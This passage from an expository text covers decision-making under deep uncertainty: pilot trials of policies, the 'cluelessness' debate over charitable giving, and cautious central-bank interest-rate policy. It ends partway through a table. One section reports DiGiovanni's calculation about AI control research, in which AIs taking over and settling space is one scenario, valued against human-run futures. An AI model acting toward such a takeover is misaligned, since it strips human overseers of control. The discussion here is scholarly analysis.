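Adaptive management turns Hirschman's observation into a method by treating each step of a policy as an experiment. Before acting, planners write down the result they expect and the result that would make them stop. They then apply the policy in some places but not others and measure the difference. In the sparrow campaign, planners could have chosen some counties at random for the killing, left similar counties alone, and then counted insects and weighed harvests in both for two years.

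Suppose the planner puts the chance that Zhu is right at 30%, with the same gain of 3% and loss of 9%. Killing sparrows everywhere has an expected value of (0.7 × 3) − (0.3 × 9) = −0.6% of the annual harvest. A trial in 2% of the country has an expected loss of 0.012% of the national harvest a year. If the trial gives the right answer, the planner will expand the killing only when it helps, which is worth an expected 0.7 × 3 = 2.1% a year from then on. If Zhu is wrong, the trial delays the killing in the rest of the country by two years.

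A trial can also produce the wrong result. If harvests vary by about 15% between counties for unrelated reasons, two groups of 20 counties will typically differ by about 5% by chance, so a real loss of 9% might not stand out. With 80 counties in each group, the typical difference falls to about 2.4%. Sparrows from neighbouring areas would also move into a small cleared area and eat its insects, so killing sparrows could look harmless in the trial even if a national campaign would do damage. No trial in a few counties would have shown how Beijing would change the quotas for the whole country.

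Frank and colleagues note that after 1978 China's leaders moved from mass campaigns towards trying out policies gradually. But such trials depend on honest reporting, and in 1958 an official running a sparrow trial would have had much the same reasons to report success as one running the full campaign.

A government can cancel a policy and still be unable to undo its effects. Mao reversed the order after about two years, which is quick for a government, but the sparrows were already gone. If China killed two billion birds and imported 250,000, it replaced one in 8,000, and the imported birds would have had to double in number 13 times to make up the loss. Both figures are doubtful, and surviving native birds probably did much of the repopulating. Leaving a quarter of each province untouched would have given the species somewhere to recover from, but nothing could have reversed the deaths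 from starvation.

Small steps work best when harm appears quickly and stops when the policy stops. The insects took about a year to become a visible problem, so a one-season trial might have recorded only the grain saved. Putting out forest fires looks good for much longer, because dead wood takes decades to build up. A trial long enough to reveal such harm may delay a policy that would have helped people. Some trials cannot be kept small. A species released in one valley may spread across a continent, whatever the result of the trial. Biologists can test beforehand what the animal eats in a cage, but it may eat something else in the wild.

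## A gift to a malaria charity and indirect effects of unknown sign

A two-year trial of the sparrow campaign in a few counties could have measured its effects on insects and harvests. Trials of mosquito nets measure how many children the nets save from malaria. But no trial can show a donor how those children and their descendants will affect the rest of the world over the next two centuries. These later effects may well be larger than the measurable ones, and she has some reasons to expect them to be good and others to expect them to be bad.

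*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated nets, at about $4.50 each. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved the life of a child under five for roughly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States. One boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick, which cost the city about $105,000. On GiveWell's figure, $105,000 spent on nets would save about 23 children. Peter Singer and other effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, therefore regard the choice between the charities as easy.

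### What the calculation leaves out

GiveWell's estimate counts the value of a longer life to the child who is saved. Greaves points out that saving a child also affects other people, and that these effects could add up to far more than the benefit to the child.

Population is the most obvious example. A child who survives adds one person for perhaps sixty years and may later have children, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Many of the studies Mogensen reviews find that lower fertility offsets the lives saved, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. The studies use different methods, each with its own weaknesses, so it is hard to tell whether nets make the population larger or smaller.

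It is also hard to tell which would be better. A growing population puts pressure on farmland, public services and wildlife. But larger populations seem to produce more inventions, and food shortages have sometimes pushed people to find better ways of growing food. Some philosophers also think that an extra life worth living is good in itself, which the two planners considering free contraceptives disagreed about. A government may also feel less pressure to run decent health services if foreign donors pay for them.

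The largest effects, if any, are further in the future. Less malaria might speed up economic growth and technology, which might slightly raise or lower the risk that humanity dies out. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies that about 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. A gift that saves one child but raises the risk of extinction by more than one part in 10¹⁶ would then do more harm than good, and nobody can estimate a gift's effects that precisely. Bostrom's figure assumes that possible future lives count as much as present ones. A donor who cares only about the next hundred years can ignore it, but she still faces the conflicting evidence about population.

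### Why these effects do not cancel

Greaves calls this kind of case complex cluelessness. The donor has some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be substantially better than the other's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

In simple cluelessness, as with the old lady crossing the road, each story about the consequences has a mirror image, but evidence that a larger population exhausts the soil is not a mirror image of evidence that it invents more things. The principle of indifference therefore does not apply, and Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires you to treat a claim as 50% likely whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

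Suppose a detective has a fingerprint that points to the butler and a motive that points to the cook. It would be odd for her to conclude that each is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. If she did, even slight new evidence against the cook, such as mud on the cook's shoes, would have to make her suspect the cook more than the butler. She would more likely say, even after seeing the mud, that she has no idea who did it.

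### A range of probabilities

One way to represent such a state of mind is with imprecise probabilities, a set of probability assignments that the evidence does not narrow down to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the malaria gift does 10 units of direct good. Its indirect effects are worth +100 if the change in population helps the world and −100 if it harms the world. If p is the probability that it helps, then

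expected value = 10 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 90.

The donor's evidence rules out any p below 35% or above 70% but does not favour any figure in between. Depending on p, the expected value of the indirect effects is between −30 and +40, and that of the whole gift is between −20 and +50. The actual result in this example would be either +110 or −90.

Suppose the wish is worth 1 and has no indirect effects. This is a simplification, since a day as a superhero also changes the future, but the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two gifts.

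A donor who insists on a single best guess might take the middle of the range, 52.5%. The malaria gift is then worth 15, so she gives to the malaria charity. A donor whose best guess is 45% gets an expected value of 0 for the malaria gift and pays for the wish instead. The choice changes at 45.5%, so two careful people with the same evidence could easily disagree.

A second rule judges each option by its lowest expected value. This is −20 for the malaria gift and 1 for the wish, so the donor must choose the wish. Mogensen objects that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely does not require it. Under this rule, the nets would have to do more than 31 units of direct good before the donor could buy them, even if almost all admissible probabilities favoured them. The rule can also require people to pay to avoid free information.

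Maximality is more permissive. It permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every admissible probability assignment. The malaria gift does better than the wish when p is 70% and worse when it is 35%, so the donor may choose either. The two gifts are not equally good, because if they were, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Raising the direct benefit of the nets from 10 to 12 only moves the range to between −18 and +52, so both gifts remain permitted.

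Maximality is attractive because it doesn't require a ranking that the evidence fails to support. But the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out an awkward consequence. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. They then offer you a second bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet the expected value of the first bet ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10, so maximality permits you to turn down each bet as it comes and miss the certain profit. To call that irrational, you would have to say that a series of rational choices can be irrational as a whole.

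Greaves has a different complaint. If maximality were the whole story, a clueless donor could choose between two charities with an easy mind, as if they were equally good, but many donors are uneasy. She considers a rule that permits an option only if no other does better on any admissible probability, but under that rule every choice the donor could make is wrong. She finds a third view more promising, on which it is indeterminate whether an option is permitted when it is best on some admissible probabilities and not on others. This would explain the discomfort, but it wouldn't help the donor decide where to send the money.

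### Mogensen's conclusion

Mogensen argues that on any reasonable probabilities, long-run effects account for nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two charities. He adds that the evidence about these effects is so poor that a rational donor's set of probabilities should include some on which giving to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value. If maximality is the right rule, a donor who cares only about doing the most good may therefore give to either Make-A-Wish or the malaria charity.

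The argument depends mostly on its claim about how widely the probabilities should spread, which Mogensen admits he cannot prove. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide a range of probabilities a body of evidence supports. In the example, a donor who could rule out every p below 46% would find the malaria gift worth at least 2, and maximality would then require her to choose it. Mogensen relies on the intuition, which is hard to deny, that nobody can be that sure about effects over thousands of years. He is inclined to share effective altruists' beliefs about charities, but he knows of no decision theory that supports those beliefs while taking both the distant future and the depth of our ignorance seriously.

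Adding a third option can change the result. Suppose a family-planning charity also does 10 units of direct good but has exactly the opposite effect on population, so its expected value is 110 − 200p.

| Expected value | p = 35% | p = 50% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | −20 | 10 | 50 |
| Family planning | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Wish | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whatever p is, at least one of the other charities is better than the wish. A stricter rule, which permits an option only if it is best on at least one admissible probability, therefore forbids the wish. Maximality still permits it, because neither of the other charities is better across the whole range. Mogensen is unsure whether such a family-planning programme exists, since there would have to be good evidence that it works and that it has no serious side effects of its own.

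### The argument from unawareness

Mogensen's donor can list some of the ways her gift might do harm. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of posts on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, that the possibilities missing from such lists create a deeper problem. His term "unawareness" covers both outcomes that nobody has thought of and outcomes that people imagine too vaguely to judge how good they would be. "Humans settle other planets", for example, could describe futures full of happy people or futures full of misery.

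A summary that DiGiovanni published in June 2026, also called *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises and a conclusion:

1. To justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, you need some reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences for everyone, would give it the higher expected value. It is not enough that the act seems good by a rule of thumb.
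2. If your understanding of the consequences is vague enough, you have no reason to expect your idealised self to rank one act higher, or to rank them equally. You should then settle for neither an exact expected value nor a rough best guess.
3. Because of unawareness, our understanding of any two acts is that vague.
4. So nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds.

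This conclusion is much broader than Mogensen's, because it covers every pair of acts. It does not mean that nothing matters, and a person who accepts it can still be honest, compassionate and good to her family. But she can no longer say that she gives to one charity rather than another because doing so will make the world better overall.

The third premise needs the most evidence. Nobody can list every way a sandwich might harm them, but people eat sandwiches without worrying. DiGiovanni explains that we can trust our judgment in such cases because we understand the relevant mechanisms and have a long record of success with similar choices. Neither is true of attempts to improve the whole future. The record of those attempts consists largely of discoveries that made a good plan seem bad. For example, warning people about the dangers of advanced AI once looked plainly helpful, but the warnings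 may have encouraged some of them to found the companies that now build it.

To illustrate the problem, he uses a calculation about research on keeping AI systems under control. Suppose the research lowers by 2 percentage points the chance that AIs take over and settle space. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to a future run by benevolent humans, 0.9 to outcomes worth nothing, and 0.1 to a future run by malevolent humans, worth −0.2. The future run by AIs is worth 0.7.

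- Benevolent human future worth 2: (0.01 × 2) − (0.001 × 0.2) − (0.02 × 0.7) = +0.0058
- Benevolent human future worth 0.2: (0.01 × 0.2) − (0.001 × 0.2) − (0.02 × 0.7) = −0.0122

DiGiovanni regards both values as plausible, since so little is known about what either humans or AIs would do with that much power. He needs only enough doubt about how much better the human future would be, because in this calculation the research does harm whenever that future is worth less than 1.42. His argument can therefore work even for the many readers who will find it hard to believe that benevolent humans might do worse than AIs that had seized control.

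### Ways out that DiGiovanni rejects

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the missing considerations favour the gift is no reason to expect them to cancel out in expectation. Suppose a donor assumes that the unknown effects of nets cancel out, and then learns of a harm she had never considered. This should change her view of what else she is missing. The harm may be a sign that there are others, or it may be the worst one, and it would be a coincidence if these two possibilities balanced exactly.

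This is less decisive than it looks. A person can expect a balance today even though almost any news would upset it, just as a gambler can think a coin is fair before seeing it land. DiGiovanni argues more convincingly that the donor already has lopsided information about her own blind spots. She hears mostly from people who share her interests, and notices the ideas that her friends find exciting. These biases may favour nets or count against them, and she can't weigh them any better than she could weigh the arguments about population.

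Other proposed strategies are meant to work however the future turns out. One is to do what has worked before. Someone in 1800 who promoted peace and careful thought would probably have done good over the next two centuries. But that success depended on familiar facts about human societies, which may be a poor guide to a future shaped by technologies nobody has yet imagined. Another strategy is to prevent irreversible changes, such as extinction. DiGiovanni objects that trying to prevent one such change may make another more likely, as in his calculation about AI research.

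A donor could also save her money, or pay for research, so that wiser people can decide later. He replies that others might follow her example and leave an urgent problem without funds, or that the research might draw attention to a worse project. He claims only that nobody can say how much weight these worries deserve when the whole future is at stake, though they seem far-fetched compared with the obvious advantages of knowing more.

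Keeping the money does not avoid the problem either. If keeping it is worth 0, the malaria gift might be better or worse, since its value ranges from −20 to +50. Greaves notes that many people respond to their doubts by giving less. But the value of half the gift ranges from −10 to +25, which still includes zero, so giving less differs from the caution about interest rates that economists derive from a formula. The donor has to do something, but that is no evidence about which choice is better.

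### Replies

In 2026 the EA Forum held an essay competition on the argument. Some replies dispute a premise, while others accept all three but disagree about what follows from them.

One reply is that people should act as if they had precise probabilities, even if they cannot say where the numbers come from. Unawareness affects every decision, including the one about the sandwich. Forecasters who predict wars and elections never have a complete list of possible outcomes, yet they give exact probabilities, and the best of them do much better than chance. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, which suggests that people can have good reasons they cannot state. On this view, predicting the distant future is a harder version of a task people already perform, and there is no point at which they should stop guessing.

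This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a number without a derivation must be arbitrary. It is less reassuring about the malaria gift, where the choice depends on whether p is above or below 45.5%. Forecasters can check their accuracy against hundreds of predictions, and proofs eventually confirm or refute mathematicians' hunches, but nobody has ever checked a prediction about whether saving a child made the next thousand years better. Still, maximality permits the donor to act on her best guess, so long as that guess is one of the admissible probabilities, because if her gift is best on that probability, no other gift can be better on all of them. She and a follower of DiGiovanni could make the same gift and disagree only about whether she had an impartial reason for preferring that charity to the others.

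Another entrant rejects the first premise, arguing that a reason can be incomplete without being arbitrary. A weak chess player who sees only two moves ahead has no idea what a grandmaster would play, but she may still have a good reason to make a particular move, such as that it protects her king. In the same way, a donor has a good reason to buy nets, because they save children, even if she cannot tell what an idealised version of herself would think. The comparison is of limited help to DiGiovanni's critics. Chess players know that protecting the king usually helps because they have seen how millions of games ended, but the donor has no such record of whether saving children improves the whole future. She does have a good reason to buy nets, but DiGiovanni disputes whether it supports a verdict about the total effect.

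The third premise, which covers every pair of acts, is open to a different challenge. Suppose you could press a button that would certainly kill everyone. Almost anyone who thinks extinction is bad would say they had an impartial reason not to press it, however little they knew about the future. Other cases are progressively less clear-cut. You could stop a group of scientists from releasing a plague intended to kill everyone, though humanity might survive the plague and be better prepared for the next one. You could dissuade a president from starting a nuclear war, or persuade a government to spend more on preventing one. Each step adds ways the act could backfire. It is unclear where your estimate stops being trustworthy, but DiGiovanni's argument requires this to happen before we reach any choice that real people face.

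DiGiovanni does offer a threshold. Two acts become impossible to compare once the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Vagueness alone is not an objection to this threshold, since baldness has no exact boundary either. But the challenge shows that the third premise needs defending case by case. Greaves strengthens the challenge by noting that decisions about going to war, raising taxes, choosing a degree or giving up caffeine also involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed, so perhaps worried donors are overreacting or are troubled by something other than conflicting reasons.

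There may also be reason to expect good effects to last longer than bad ones, because people have strong motives to notice and repair damage to their own health and safety, and no similar motive to undo improvements. One entry argues that this makes it reasonable to expect benefits to persist in cases such as education, which also helps people to recognise mistakes. In the malaria example, if later generations could be relied on to limit the expected indirect harm to 8 instead of 30, the gift would be worth at least 2 and would be better than the wish throughout the range. But people are much better at repairing harm to themselves than harm to wildlife or to those not yet born, and some damage, such as extinction, leaves nobody to repair it.

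The most ingenious reply accepts maximality and uses it against the conclusion. The donor in the table above could give half her money to the malaria charity and half to family planning. If the effects of each gift are in proportion to its size, the expected value of the split is

½(200p − 90) + ½(110 − 200p) = 10,

whatever p is. The split beats the wish on every admissible probability, so even maximality forbids the wish once the donor can divide her money. The result is general. Whenever an option is not the best on any probability in a continuous range, some mixture of the others beats it on all of them. Finding that mixture is another matter. It was easy here only because the two charities had exactly opposite indirect effects, and a donor who is unaware of most of the effects cannot tell which gifts would offset each other.

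*A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that people can have consequentialist reasons for an act even if it is not better under every admissible probability, and that they can coherently set unawareness aside by giving more weight to simple, robust arguments. The argument that nets save children is a very simple one. DiGiovanni replies that the preference for simplicity itself needs support, because a donor needs a reason to think that simple arguments are a good guide to total consequences and not just to those that are easy to describe.

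### Bracketing

The donor's reason for buying nets was that they save children, and she could act on that alone. Bracketing means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and choosing based on the rest. She sets aside the indirect effects because they range from −30 to +40 and she cannot say whether they are good or bad. That leaves 10 for the malaria gift and 1 for the wish, so she buys the nets.

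The donor still thinks the indirect effects might be very large, and she does not assume that they cancel out. She claims only that they give her no usable reason for or against the gift, whereas the lives saved give her a reason to make it. If she is right, people who want to do good should mostly concentrate on the near future, where they have some idea of what their actions will do.

However, the answer can depend on how the donor groups the effects. Suppose she learns that the indirect effects include certain environmental damage worth −15, and that all the others together range from −15 to +55. The total range is still −30 to +40. But if she sets aside only the effects whose sign is unknown, she is left with 10 − 15 = −5, and she should pay for the wish instead, although only her grouping of the effects has changed. Defenders of bracketing need to say which grouping is right, and it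 is not obvious that any of them is.

Comparing options in pairs can also lead in a circle. Imagine two more charities whose effects are fully known.

| | Direct effects | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 12 | −5 |
| Malaria charity | 10 | −30 to +40 |
| Charity B | 8 | 0 |

The donor cannot tell whether A or the malaria charity has better indirect effects, so she compares only their direct effects and prefers A, by 12 to 10. For the same reason, she prefers the malaria charity to B, by 10 to 8. But she knows all the effects of A and B, and in total B is better, by 8 to 7. So whichever charity she picks, she prefers another. She could avoid this circle by ignoring the indirect effects of all three, but then she would choose A while knowing that B does more good.

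DiGiovanni also doubts how strong a bracketed reason is. If the indirect effects really did cancel out, the total effect would be the 10 units of direct good, which would make a powerful case for giving. Under bracketing, those 10 units may be a small part of a total that is badly negative. A donor who cares about suffering wherever it occurs cannot stop caring about the rest just because she cannot estimate it. Yet most people would pull a drowning stranger out of a river without first asking how the rescue would affect the next thousand years, and it would be strange to tell them that they had no good reason to do so. Bracketing fits that judgment better than any of the other rules, despite its problems.

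### Where the disagreement lies

Nobody in this debate doubts that nets save lives or that a gift may have large effects the donor cannot foresee. Her choice depends largely on how little she knows about those effects. If her evidence kept p above 46%, the best guess, the worst case, maximality and bracketing would all favour the malaria charity over the wish. DiGiovanni's third premise implies that the evidence never narrows the probabilities enough, whatever the choice. This seems too strong, as the button case shows. A more modest version, limited to gifts whose main effects may lie centuries away, is much harder to refute.

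If someone grants that she is this ignorant, the remaining dispute is over the other two premises. DiGiovanni thinks the least settled questions are whether an impartial reason has to take account of all the consequences, and whether people should always be willing to make a best guess.

The answers lead to different gifts. A donor who thinks an impartial reason can leave out the effects she is clueless about will probably choose bed nets or something else with quick, measurable benefits. One who thinks she must always form a best guess about the total has to consider population, politics and the risk of extinction as well as the lives saved, and may end up supporting a cause with no measurable results in her lifetime. Someone who rejects only the third premise, because she thinks a few cautious steps are exceptions to it, might save her money or spend it on research. A donor who accepts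 the whole argument can still give to the malaria charity out of compassion for the children it saves, without claiming that this is best for the world.

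## Setting interest rates when the effect of a change is uncertain

The malaria donor could not tell whether the indirect effects of her gift would be good or bad. A central bank's economists, by contrast, are confident that higher interest rates reduce inflation, because households and firms borrow and spend less, but they don't know by how much or how soon. Since they know the direction of the effect, they can calculate how cautious to be.

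A central bank also has a clearer objective than most planners. Economists usually write it as a loss function, a formula for how bad an outcome is, which the bank tries to make as small as possible. The simplest version is

loss = (inflation − target)²

Squaring the gap between inflation and its target makes a miss of two percentage points four times as bad as a miss of one, and makes inflation below the target as bad as inflation above it. Many central banks also count unemployment. Such a formula can only approximate people's welfare, but the problems described here would arise even if it measured welfare perfectly.

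### How a well-meant policy can add to the swings

A central bank takes time to respond to a disturbance (the inside lag), and its response takes more time to affect the economy (the outside lag). In a 1953 essay, *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*, the economist Milton Friedman asked what it takes for a policy with such delays to do any good. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) explains that both the timing and the size of the policy have to match the disturbance.

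The condition follows from the variance of a sum. Let X be the fluctuations in national income without the policy, and Y the fluctuations that the policy adds. Then

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2ρ × SD(X) × SD(Y),

where SD is the standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between the two. A perfectly timed policy has a ρ of −1. Suppose the policy is as large as the disturbance and both have a variance of 1. The total is 2 + 2ρ, which is below 1 only if ρ is below −0.5. At −0.4 it is 1.2, so the policy makes income 20% more variable than if the bank had done nothing. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.5 means that the policy pushes in the right direction two-thirds of the time. A full-size policy that is right less often than that does harm.

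Delay alone can make a policy useless or harmful. Suppose income rises and falls smoothly over a five-year cycle, and the policy would cancel these swings exactly if it took effect on time. If it takes effect ten months late, the correlation ρ between its effects and the swings is −0.5, and the variance of income is the same as it would be without the policy. If it takes effect fifteen months late, ρ is 0 and the variance doubles.

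A smaller policy can still help. If it is k times as large as the disturbance and the correlation between them is ρ, the total variance is (1 + k² + 2ρk) times the variance of the disturbance alone. The total is lowest when k = −ρ. With a correlation of −0.4, a policy 40% as large as the disturbance reduces the variance by 16%.

Friedman drew the more drastic conclusion that the law should make the central bank increase the money supply at a steady, known rate, because he doubted that anyone knew enough about the lags. Bordo and Schwartz support such a rule but report mixed results from simulations of it. Friedman found that it would have outperformed the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, between the world wars. For the years from the Second World War to the mid-1960s, most studies found that the Federal Reserve did better than a rule of 3% or 4% growth would have. The rule did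 better again in a study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech he gave as vice chair of the Federal Reserve, concludes that Friedman was right about the importance of uncertainty but that his rule fared less well.

### Brainard's case for doing less

In 1967 William Brainard examined a bank that does not know how strong its own policy is. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, apply his argument to interest rates. Suppose inflation will be ε points above target if the bank does nothing. Each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by φ points on average, but the true effect is uncertain and has a variance of σ². If the bank raises the rate by r points,

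expected loss = (ε − φr)² + σ²r².

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the variance that the bank itself creates, which grows with the size of the rate change. If σ were zero, the bank would choose r = ε/φ and hit the target exactly. Otherwise the loss is smallest when

r = (ε/φ) × φ² / (φ² + σ²).

The bank should therefore multiply the response it would choose under certainty by φ²/(φ² + σ²), a number below 1. Economists call this Brainard's attenuation principle. For example, suppose inflation is heading for two points above target, and a one-point rise in the rate will lower it by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, with equal probability. The mean effect is φ = 1 and its standard deviation is σ = 0.5, so the multiplier is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the bank should raise the rate by 1.6 points instead of 2.

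| Rise in the interest rate | Average miss | Square of average miss | Added variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

At 1.6, the bank accepts a small expected miss from its target in exchange for a lower risk of a large one. But most of the gain comes from acting at all. Doing nothing is four times as bad as ignoring the uncertainty, so Brainard's principle is a weak justification for waiting.

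Uncertainty about the state of the economy is not by itself a reason for the bank to do less. Suppose the bank knows exactly how much a rate rise lowers inflation, but inflation could be heading for anywhere from 0 to 4 points above target, with an average of 2. This uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the bank does, so the best rate rise is still the one that would offset an excess of 2 points.

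Policymakers sometimes confuse uncertainty about the state of the economy with uncertainty about the effect of a rate change. In the late 1990s, American unemployment was lower than many analysts thought compatible with stable inflation. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, persuaded his colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising rates, and then repeated the advice. Inflation fell and employment grew by 9.3 million. Jefferson treats this as an application of Brainard's reasoning. But Greenspan suspected that new technology had made the economy more productive, which is a view about the economy's state. His best estimate of future inflation was lower than other people's, and that is a better justification for waiting.

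Brainard noticed an exception. Suppose a bank knows how much extra spending a boom will cause and how much a rate rise will remove, but not how strongly spending affects prices. If the effect on prices is strong, the boom causes more inflation, but the rate rise also prevents more. A rise that cancels the extra spending therefore keeps inflation on target however strongly spending affects prices, so the bank has no reason to hold back. Other links between a shock and the strength of the policy's effect can even justify a response larger than the one needed to offset the shock.

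### When the public expects caution

Brainard's calculation leaves out the public's expectations. Firms that expect higher inflation raise their own prices, which causes some of the inflation they expected. Dupraz and colleagues add this effect to the model and find that caution can be self-defeating.

If everyone sees the same two-point shock coming and knows that the bank will offset only 80% of it, people expect inflation to end up 0.4 points above target, and firms build this into their prices. The bank then faces pressure of 2.4 points and offsets 80% of it, which leaves 0.48 points, so people expect still more inflation. The process settles when the pressure reaches 2.5 points. The bank then raises the rate by 2 points, as much as if it had ignored the uncertainty, and inflation is still 0.5 points above target. (The rate in this model is the real interest rate, which is what borrowers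 pay minus expected inflation.) The expected loss is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, compared with 1.00 for a bank that ignores the uncertainty.

If the shock surprises the public, expectations have no time to adjust and Brainard's advice still holds. The best plan is therefore to promise a full response to foreseen shocks and to be cautious only about surprises. If a bank cannot make that promise believable, Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does.

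The basic model probably overstates the harm caution does, because it assumes that the public knows exactly how strong the policy is while the bank does not. In another version, people learn about the shock gradually, and the bank can be cautious at first but must eventually raise the rate by the full amount. The Banque de France says in a summary that the model is too stylised to estimate how much harm caution does in practice.

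### Worst cases, lasting inflation and experiments

The central bank in Brainard's model assigns probabilities to the possible sizes of its policy's effect. Planners who cannot assign such probabilities can use robust control. They list the models of the economy that might be true and choose the policy whose worst result across those models is least bad, much as a pessimistic donor judges each gift by its lowest expected value.

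In the example, the two models have strengths of 0.5 and 1.5. If the bank raises the rate by 1.6 points and the policy turns out to be weak, inflation ends up 1.2 points above target. If it raises the rate by 2 points, the worst miss is 1 point in either direction. A bank that plans for the worst therefore chooses the full 2 points, without Brainard's caution. Dupraz and colleagues report that studies of monetary policy that plan for the worst usually recommend stronger action than under certainty. The economist Gadi Barlevy argued in 2011 that this result comes less from the method than from the situations people have applied it to, and gave examples in which planning for the worst calls for caution.

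Both methods favour stronger action when the bank is unsure how long inflation will last. Suppose inflation is one point above target, and a fixed share of the excess carries over from each year to the next. If the share is 70% and the bank does nothing, the squared misses add up to 1/(1 − 0.7²), or about 2.0. If the share is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, the totals are 1.3 and 5.3, which average 3.3. The average share is still 70%, but the expected total is about two-thirds higher, so the bank has more reason to act early.

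Uncertainty can also justify experiments. *Cautious Monetary Policy* (Ferrara, 2025) reviews work by Beck and Wieland in which a bank may do better with larger rate changes because it learns from the results. After a quarter-point rise, the weak and strong versions of the policy in the example differ by a quarter of a point of inflation, which ordinary fluctuations would hide. After a two-point rise, they differ by two points. But a central bank cannot leave some counties out, as planners could have done with the sparrow campaign, so a mistake affects the whole country. What the bank learns may also no longer hold if the economy changes.

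### What the Federal Reserve does

Ferrara used data from 1983 to 2018 to test whether the Federal Reserve does less when uncertainty is high. The measure of uncertainty was the typical width of the error margins around forecasts of many economic variables. Ferrara first estimated a Taylor rule, an equation that describes how a central bank changes its interest rate when inflation and output change. The Federal Reserve responded less to both when uncertainty was higher. Ferrara then examined shocks to demand that set off a boom. The Federal Reserve raised rates by less after these shocks if uncertainty was high, and inflation rose more and unemployment fell more than after similar shocks when uncertainty was lower.

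The larger swings seem to result from the Federal Reserve's caution, but they don't show that it made a mistake. Ferrara explains the results with a bank that sees only a noisy signal of each shock. If shocks and noise are equally variable, the bank should expect a shock of 1 point when it sees a signal of 2 points. It responds fully to that estimate, but its response looks cautious to anyone who later learns the shock's true size. This is consistent with the earlier point about the state of the economy, because the bank holds back relative to the raw data but not relative to its best estimate. A better-informed bank would have steadied the economy more, but a bank that responded more strongly to the same information might have done worse. Uncertainty may also change how firms set prices, and Ferrara's tests cannot separate that from the effect of weaker policy.

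### The Lucas critique

Estimates like these describe how people behaved under the policies of the time. In the 1960s many economists relied on such estimates to choose new policies. Unemployment had been lower in years of higher inflation, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment permanently by accepting more inflation.

Lucas explained why this reasoning fails in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The relationships in an economic model come from people's decisions, and people decide partly by predicting what the government will do. A change of policy changes those predictions, which changes the relationships the government was relying on. For example, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake some of the general rise for stronger demand for their own goods. Once they expect the higher inflation, the extra output disappears.

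Lucas showed that the errors can be large. An investment tax credit cuts the tax bill of firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms expected any credit to be permanent. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions, and firms have more reason to buy now if the credit will soon end. Lucas calculated that if firms expect a credit to last one year on average after five years without one, it would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He thought a more realistic model of delays would reduce the figure somewhat.

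A model with this fault can still make good short-term forecasts, because policy usually changes little from one quarter to the next. Its forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. The simulations of Friedman's rule have the same fault if they assume that people would have behaved under the rule as they did without it.

Lucas argued that economists can predict how people will respond to a policy rule if the government adopts and explains it, but not how they will respond to a series of unexplained decisions. He added that no theory shows rules to be better in general. A gifted official might outperform every rule, but nobody could show this in advance.

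### Why the best choice each time can be the wrong policy

Friedman argued for rules on the grounds that policymakers know too little about the effects of their decisions. Fischer (1988) points out a logical weakness in this argument in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*. If following a rule would steady the economy, a central bank with discretion, meaning the freedom to decide each case as it comes, could follow the rule and still depart from it when necessary. Discretion therefore seemed at least as good as any rule.

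Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that choosing the best action in each period can lead to a worse result than following a rule, even if everyone agrees on the objective and the government knows exactly what its actions will do.

One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the houses would be worth 10 to their owners, that floods would do 50 of damage, and that levees would cost the government 30. Once the houses are there, the government's best choice is to build the levees. People foresee this and build the houses, and society loses 20. If they had believed that the government would never build levees, they would not have built there, and society would have lost nothing. Similarly, once someone has invented a drug, it is best to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expect this, fewer of them will invest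 in new ones.

Their main example is inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by one point for each point of surprise inflation:

unemployment = 5 − (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose also that society's loss is (inflation)² + 4 × unemployment. The bank would like to promise zero inflation.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
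|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the bank keeps it | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
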